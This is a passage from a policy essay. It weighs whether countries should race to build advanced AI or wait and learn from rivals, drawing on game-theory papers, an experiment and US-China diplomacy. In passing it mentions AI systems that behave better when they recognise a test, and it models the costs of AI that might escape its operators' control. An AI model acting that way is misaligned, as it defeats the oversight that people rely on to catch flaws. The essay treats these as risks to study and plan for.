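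Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. At the normal pace, both countries expect 70. A country that accelerates alone expects 82 minus the shared cost. If that cost is 5, both accelerate and each expects 65. If the cost is 20, neither gains by accelerating alone. But if one accelerates, the other does better by accelerating too, so each needs to trust the other to keep to the normal pace.

The result is less bleak when development takes many rounds and brings some benefit along the way. Suppose the shared cost is 3 and there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round. If each country has to fix its pace in advance, both keep the normal pace if each earns at least 1 more per round when both do so than it would by speeding up alone.

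Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage for the second country would change the game. If the values were reversed, with 40 for the first country and 100 for the second, neither would accelerate. AGI would still be built, because their model assumes it is certain to arrive. If they dropped that assumption too, the two countries would again face something like the volunteer's dilemma. Whether a technology attracts too many testers or too few depends largely on whether the first or the second adopter benefits more.

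### Would self-interest stop the race?

Two papers from 2026 examine when rivals would slow down voluntarily. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, two states each choose once whether to pause or race to superintelligence, and racing carries an assumed 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A safe victory is worth 1, defeat is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state, where C can be much greater than 1.

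Their formulas give two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, a state pauses if its rival does, and above the higher one, it pauses whatever the rival does. For two equally capable states, the figures are as follows.

| Assumptions | Pauses if the rival does | Pauses regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
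| Loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize, little uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on trust. Below the lower one, both states race. If one state is well ahead, it may let its rival go first. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both behaved alike. Under the assumptions in the table's first row, the leader pauses while the follower races if C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. The follower's chance of winning rises from 12 to 38 per cent, but the leader accepts the worse odds because racing would add to a risk that it shares.

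A pause in this model is milder than a ban, because even if both states pause, one later wins safely and the other may still be dominated. The result also depends on the 15 per cent risk. At 5 per cent, a state in the first row joins a mutual pause only if C is above 2.9. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to sustain with more than two competitors. They argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. These are good evidence of concern, but a government can be concerned and still put C below 1.6.

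In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can continuously adjust their speed and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and AI can advance faster. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

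To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profit by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10, and safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profit grows about 5 percentage points a year faster. If the yearly risk of disaster is below 5 per cent, they race, and no stable arrangement keeps both at the pace of safety. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses about 10 points of growth a year, so if the risk is above 10 per cent, it prefers to slow down even if its rival doesn't, and a permanent race is no longer stable. Between 5 and 10 per cent, either outcome can last, and both firms prefer the slower one.

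Secrecy can lead firms to abandon a slower pace. If firms see each other's progress only after a lag, one can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. If the safe pace is half of full speed, racing in secret for six months gives it a lead worth three months of full-speed progress. So when the risk is in the middle range, the slower pace may last only if the lag is short, but when the risk is high enough, it lasts however long the lag is.

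Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps, whereas Armstrong and his colleagues found that better information increases the danger. The results differ because rivals can respond to what they learn in only one of the models. In the older model, teams choose once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to cut corners. In the newer one, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow. Governments and AI companies make decisions repeatedly, so the newer assumption seems closer to their situation, provided they can see what their rivals are doing.

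### An experiment on falling behind

All these results describe what calculating players would do. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested what people do. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies, and analysed 338 people in 172 pairs.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half, and Unsafe also paid more in every round. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company that went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

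In the group with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would expect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. Participants in that group still chose Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time, almost the same share as in the 60 per cent group. The share in the 10 per cent group was 64 per cent.

The researchers had registered two predictions before the experiment, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 per cent made no measurable difference, and people's general taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, didn't predict how often they chose Unsafe. The researchers added the group with a 10 per cent maximum risk later, and it differed in other ways. South Africans made up 69 per cent of that group, compared with 23 per cent of the group with a 60 per cent maximum. Once the researchers controlled for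 nationality and other traits, the effect of the maximum risk was no longer statistically significant.

The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers ran afterwards. The clearest finding is that players copied their opponents. After an opponent chose Unsafe, a player's odds of doing the same were almost twice as high, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. In the preregistered statistical model, which accounts for each pair's general tendency, the effect is less than half as large and just misses the usual threshold for significance.

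The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Players who fell behind were more likely to choose Unsafe if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. This effect is barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). The two versions differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, falling behind was associated with slightly less risk-taking. A fairer summary is that people respond to a rival's recklessness, and that falling behind may matter too.

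The experiment's design also limits what a government can learn from it. The prize was small and a setback hurt only the winner, so the results don't show how people would treat a shared danger. Setbacks came only at the end, so nobody could see a rival's setback and then change course.

### Who free-rides on what

The experiment offers one test of whether competitors free-ride on each other's restraint. Free-riders should choose Unsafe more often when their opponents have been Safe, but the participants tended to match their opponents. Restraint was therefore less naive than the prisoner's dilemma suggests, although many players still took risks against careful opponents.

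Behaviour outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development in September 2026, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run rival American companies, soon voiced support. This looks like matching, but public agreement commits them to little. Anthropic's decision in February to pause only if it has a significant lead is neither matching nor free-riding, because it depends on the company's position and not on whether others are careful.

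There is clearer evidence of underinvestment in safety research than of free-riding. OpenAI committed 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of superhuman AI, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it reportedly never kept the commitment and disbanded the team in 2024. This would be free-riding only if the company had been counting on others to do the work. It seems more likely that its products needed the same chips. Developers also have some reason to fund safety research, because several of its techniques make a model more useful to customers.

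A rival's safety research may require its most advanced models, because results from weaker ones may not carry over. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe this as one of the arguments for racing. If it is right, slowing the rival down would also slow the research a waiting country hopes to use. Most countries can't run experiments on such models, so they would have to contribute money, staff or work on smaller models.

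The free-riding account fits the disclosure of accidents best. A company that reports a failure faces embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit, while its competitors learn from the failure without facing either. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, both firms can gain from disclosing progress. If they commit to revealing what they have built before they release it, neither can race in secret. A waiting country is therefore more likely to learn about a rival's capabilities through a mutual arrangement than to get honest accident reports from a rival that receives nothing in return.

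Fudenberg and Koh's model also leaves out free-riding on safety research, because safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms spend. If each firm left the work to the other, and safety advanced at a quarter of full speed instead of half, the two thresholds in the invented example would rise from 5 and 10 per cent to 7.5 and 15. At a yearly risk of 6 per cent, the firms could have settled on the slower pace before, but now they could only race. Anyone who speeds up safety research, including a country that builds no advanced models, can lower the thresholds again. Stafford and colleagues' finding is a reason to choose that research with care, since making the most powerful version of a technology only somewhat safer may persuade both sides to use it.

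## Choose how closely to follow, and whether to test together

A government can choose from several positions between going first and waiting until a rival has learned everything, and it can hold more than one of them at once.

| Position | What it needs | When it fails | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small trials at home | A setting where a failure does little damage, and someone with authority to stop | The flaw appears only at scale or after years | Trials keep passing, then trouble starts in full use |
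| Testing with others | A partner who reports bad results as well as good ones | The partner wants something else from the exchange | The country learns of the partner's accidents from the press |
| Close following | Engineers, equipment and access to the leader's ideas | Flaws take longer to appear than the follower takes to copy | The follower launches before anyone has explained the leader's accidents |
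| Withstanding a rival's lead | Defences and backups that work against systems the country doesn't have | The lead grows faster than the defences | Exercises against the rival's newest products go badly |
| Waiting | Someone paid to watch, and a date for deciding | Nobody decides | Companies and ministries adopt the technology on their own |

### China's fast following

*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a Chinese strategy that some observers call "fast follow". China expects to take about ten years to catch up in chipmaking. Until then it accepts less computing power and weaker models, and tries to keep the gap to a year or two by smuggling chips and copying American advances. It hopes to gain an advantage by using its models sooner in factories, robots and weapons.

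Scarce chips probably explain most of China's lag, and fast following is how China makes the best of the shortage. We can test this by asking what China would do with more chips. Huawei can't make enough to meet demand. When the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on 16 November 2026, China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Governments don't usually protest at losing something they had decided to do without. Chinese companies can buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence, but Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, says they have ordered few because China is building its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That looks like a decision to depend less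 on America, not to go slower.

The essay also suggests that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise a lag of one or two years would alarm them. That argument is less convincing now that Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence and Z.AI plans to build systems that improve themselves.

China is therefore a poor model for a country that wants to wait out of caution. Most estimates put it only about six months behind, and a follower that close learns only about failures that show up within six months. An airliner introduced six months after the Comet would have been carrying passengers before the first Comet broke up.

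Close followers don't necessarily copy the leader's caution. In DigiChina's *Forum* comments on Shanghai's World AI Conference of July 2026, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Chinese decision-makers gave the safety of the underlying models low priority while those models lagged, and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, Beijing's statements are firmer. Xi Jinping's speech to the conference mentioned loss of control, which Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls his first known reference to that risk in AI.

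If Lu is right, a follower becomes cautious only when its capabilities are close enough to the leader's for it to feel the danger, as Huawei's Eric Xu also suggested. She leaves open whether China's shift is opportunistic, since China also wants foreign governments to see it as a responsible leader. Whatever the motive, a follower can learn methods from papers and products, but precautions depend on trained testers and on managers willing to stop a project, and it has to develop those itself.

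### Withstanding a rival's lead

A country can also prepare for a rival to get ahead. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by the research organisation RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to artificial general intelligence, whatever course the technology takes. They recommend making the country's AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. For example, a country whose missile submarines would survive a first strike has less reason to panic when its rival builds something new.

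Rideout can lower the cost of delay (D). If preparations halved the chance that waiting leads to permanent subordination, they would lower D as much as a sabotage threat that stopped half of a rival's bids for dominance, with less risk of war.

People who favour that threat doubt that a great power would ride out a rival's lead. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into a permanent advantage. The paper does not reply directly to Rideout, but if it is right, Rideout calls for more patience than governments have.

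*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND analyst, argues that the deterrence camp's threat isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither could be sure enough of the other's progress to justify starting a war. This argument is strong against a threat to bomb, but weaker against a threat to secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, which needs no missiles.

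Rideout has a different weakness for anyone who fears loss of control. Frelinger and Mueller don't aim to slow the race, so their strategy tries to limit the damage from a disaster without making one less likely. Participants in a RAND exercise about an AI crisis still thought such preparation was essential. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that they gave priority to rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed response plan, which a country must have before the crisis begins.

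Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, also for RAND, goes further and argues that resilience is a competitive advantage. He builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. If AI regularly causes such accidents, Jackson argues, the country that keeps the most benefit after subtracting the damage will win. He notes that the American and Chinese strategies both discuss managing AI risk but don't treat doing so as a source of advantage.

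He illustrates the argument with a runner-up whose accident costs are 5 per cent lower than the leader's. Suppose AI brings each country 100 a year and accidents cost the leader 90. The runner-up then keeps 14.5 a year, against the leader's 10, and makes up a two-year head start in a little over four years. If the leader's costs were 103, it would lose 3 a year while the runner-up gained about 2. But if accidents cost the leader only 10 a year, the runner-up would need 360 years to catch up. Resilience can therefore decide the contest only if accidents use up most of what AI brings in, and Jackson says that incidents so far have been fairly cheap.

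His example also assumes that the runner-up is more resilient than the leader. Late adopters can learn from the leader's mistakes and avoid its huge investment, but the leader learns too, and has more practice at handling failures. In Jackson's worst scenarios the accidents cross borders, so a country that hasn't adopted AI suffers some of the harm without getting any of the benefits.

### Trials at home and safety in parallel

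A country can learn about a technology from a small trial at home, without relying on a rival. It can stop the trial when it likes, and nobody can hide the result from it. But it learns only about harms that appear quickly and at small scale. A trial of a few hundred workers for a year would not have revealed the harm from vinyl chloride, and AI systems that recognise a test may behave better during it.

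Testing together can raise the chance of a warning further, because a country that takes part sees the result for itself. If joining a test of AI agents raised disclosure from 0.7 to 1 and understanding from 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a warning (q) would rise from the earlier estimate of 0.30 to 0.51, enough to make waiting worthwhile in the base example.

The United States and China are a long way from testing models jointly. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, proposes a more modest approach, "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan thinks binding agreements are probably impossible for now, so each country would reduce the risks for its own reasons, whatever the other does. They would exchange information about emerging threats and about how to test models for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or evading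 an operator's control. He also thinks Americans could learn from how China registers and tests models, without copying its controls on speech.

Testing together is difficult because working out how to test for a dangerous ability can be close to working out how to build it. Sheehan would share a technique, even with an adversary, if it made models 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable. If the details are too sensitive to share, officials could discuss general approaches to testing.

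Sheehan's proposal doesn't depend on trust. An official may lie about taking a risk seriously, but a technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought about it. This is useful, though it tests what they understand more than what they do, and action was the weakest of the four steps in the estimate of q. Sheehan would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser chip controls, because he thinks a reluctant concession wouldn't produce real safety work. He accepts that parallel efforts may not be enough.

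### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, called for a direct line between the two governments more than two years before they agreed to one. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, they announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue (both governments' announcements are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

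Washington and Beijing already had a hotline and a telephone link between their defence ministries. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* argues that a dedicated channel would be faster and more resilient, with better expertise and agreed procedures. The governments might use it to report that thieves had stolen and spread a powerful model, or that a hijacked AI system was attacking infrastructure in several countries.

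Two months later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert. It cited Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

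Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details about what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this. The leaders were still discussing AI safety three days after the new chip restrictions, which is mildly encouraging for Sheehan's hope of keeping the two subjects apart.

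Even if the channel raised disclosure from 0.7 to 0.9, q for misbehaving agents would rise only from 0.30 to 0.39, still short of the 0.45 that waiting requires in the base example. A channel between governments also carries only what companies have told their governments, and OpenAI itself took weeks to notice the Medicare breach.

### Countries without frontier laboratories

Most countries have no laboratory that can build a frontier model, so in that sense they wait by default. Their choice doesn't affect whether the superpowers go ahead, so the chance of a test (r) is close to 1 and shared harm (s) makes little difference to the comparison. They still choose when to let ministries, hospitals and banks use the technology. A country whose officials already paste documents into a foreign chatbot has stopped waiting, perhaps without realizing it.

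Such a country can gain a lot from waiting a few months if somebody uses the time to find out what went wrong for earlier customers. As a buyer, it can also require prompt reporting of accidents in its contracts. A contract wouldn't have helped Australia with the Medicare breach, because the agent came from an internal test. Governments therefore need a duty to report that covers people who aren't customers.

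The US-China channel doesn't cover other countries. China has set up a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes in DigiChina as a bet that developing countries priced out of American models will want an alternative. She won't believe it is gaining ground until a wider range of countries joins. A country considering membership could ask whether members will receive reports of accidents involving Chinese models, since those reports would be worth more to it than cheap access. Whether or not these countries join, some safeguards require their help, such as better physical security at biological laboratories everywhere, an example given by Singer (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment.

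### Profiting from someone else's accident

Jackson observes that late adopters learn from the harms early adopters suffer. Those harms can include deaths, and it is reasonable to object that a country shouldn't plan to benefit from them.

The usual reply, that the rival chose to go first, answers only a complaint from the rival's government, which weighed the risk and expected to gain. The people who were hurt, such as the German babies harmed by thalidomide, did not make that choice.

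However, their complaint is against the people who sold the drug, not the countries that waited. Frances Kelsey's refusal to license thalidomide hurt no German family, and licensing it would have saved none. It matters whether waiting causes the test. If the rival would test anyway, waiting adds no harm. If the rival tests only because the country held back, then in the base example the country has moved an expected loss of 40 from its own people to somebody else's.

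A government that gave harm abroad more than 35 per cent of the weight of harm at home would then lose its advantage of 14 from waiting. This standard is strict because it ignores what the rival's people gain by having the technology sooner. With those gains included, the rival is only 14 worse off testing first than following, so waiting loses its advantage only if the government values foreigners as much as its own citizens.

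A follower becomes responsible for a rival's accident when it helps cause it, for instance by encouraging a programme it believes is unsafe or by keeping quiet about a flaw it has found. Keeping quiet doesn't serve the follower's interests, because it learns nothing new from an accident caused by a flaw it already knows about, some of the damage may reach it, and the only thing it could gain is a weaker rival.

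A follower also owes something after an accident, because it has benefited. In the base example, promising to spend 40 on relief costs 4 on average, which still leaves most of the advantage of waiting. Investigators are also more likely to share their findings with a country that sends help. The follower should pass the warning on, unlike the chemical companies that told each other about the dangers of vinyl chloride but didn't tell workers or regulators.

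The objection is strongest when the country could have learned the same thing with less harm. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects fatal mistakes by military AI to recur until a catastrophe forces a rethink, and says in VOA's report that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". A government that could have run a trial or simulation but relied on foreign casualties instead has no good excuse.

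### Two choices worked through

The table applies the rule to software that decides benefit claims and to an advanced AI system that might escape its operators' control. The value of a sound technology (V) is 100 in both cases.

| Input | Benefit-claims software | AI that might escape | What the figures rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flaw (p) | 0.2 | 0.05 | Guesses |
| Size of the harm (L) | 150 | 2,000 | Past compensation bills for the software, a guess for the AI |
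| Chance of a warning (q) | 0.46 | 0.30 | Guesses at each of the four steps |
| Shared harm (s) | 0.05 | 1 | Fairly safe for the software, an assumption for the AI |
| Chance that the rival tests (r) | 0.95 | 1 | What rivals are already doing |
| Cost of delay (D) | 6 | 17 | Budgets for the software, mostly a guess for the AI |

**Claims software.** Going first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50. Under the rule, the advantage of waiting is 0.95 × 0.2 × 150 × (0.46 − 0.05) − 0.8 × 6, or about 7, so waiting is worth about 57. Going first would be better if the chance of a flaw were below about 9 per cent.

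A trial in one province beats both. Suppose it exposes a twentieth of the claimants, takes a year at a cost of 4, and catches a flaw eight times in ten. The trial is then worth 0.8 × 96 − 0.2 × (0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 150), or about 70. It is better than waiting as long as it catches more than about 35 per cent of flaws, which is a modest requirement because the people the software harms live nearby and can complain.

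For **AI that might escape**, the rule gives 0.05 × 2,000 × (0.30 − 1) − 0.95 × 17 = −86. This greatly overstates the case for going first, because the rule counts both the rival's disaster and the waiting country's own, and ruin can happen only once. With ruin counted once, waiting is worth 0.95 × 83 − 0.05 × 2,000 = −21 and going first is worth −5. The difference of 16 is the cost of delay.

Even that advantage is easily lost if the rival continues regardless, because each percentage point that a second project adds to the chance of disaster lowers the expected payoff by 21. Joining is therefore worse than waiting if it adds more than about 0.8 points, and a second project with an independent 5 per cent chance of failure would add nearly 5.

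The waiting country can improve its position by sharing safety techniques. If one of Sheehan's techniques cut the rival's chance of disaster by a quarter, to 3.75 per cent, waiting would be worth about 5 instead of −21, slightly better than if nobody built the system. Sharing would also make the rival slightly more capable, but this would cancel the benefit only if it raised the chance of permanent subordination by more than 5 percentage points. Backups that protected the waiting country from a tenth of the damage would add another 7 or 8.

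The 5 per cent chance of disaster is the least certain guess in the table, but it hardly affects the 0.8-point limit, which is roughly D divided by the sum of V and L. The limit is more sensitive to the guess about D. If waiting adds 10 points to the chance of subordination, rather than the 3 assumed here, the limit rises to about 2.4 points. Even then, joining makes sense only if the second project shares at least half of its risk with the first.
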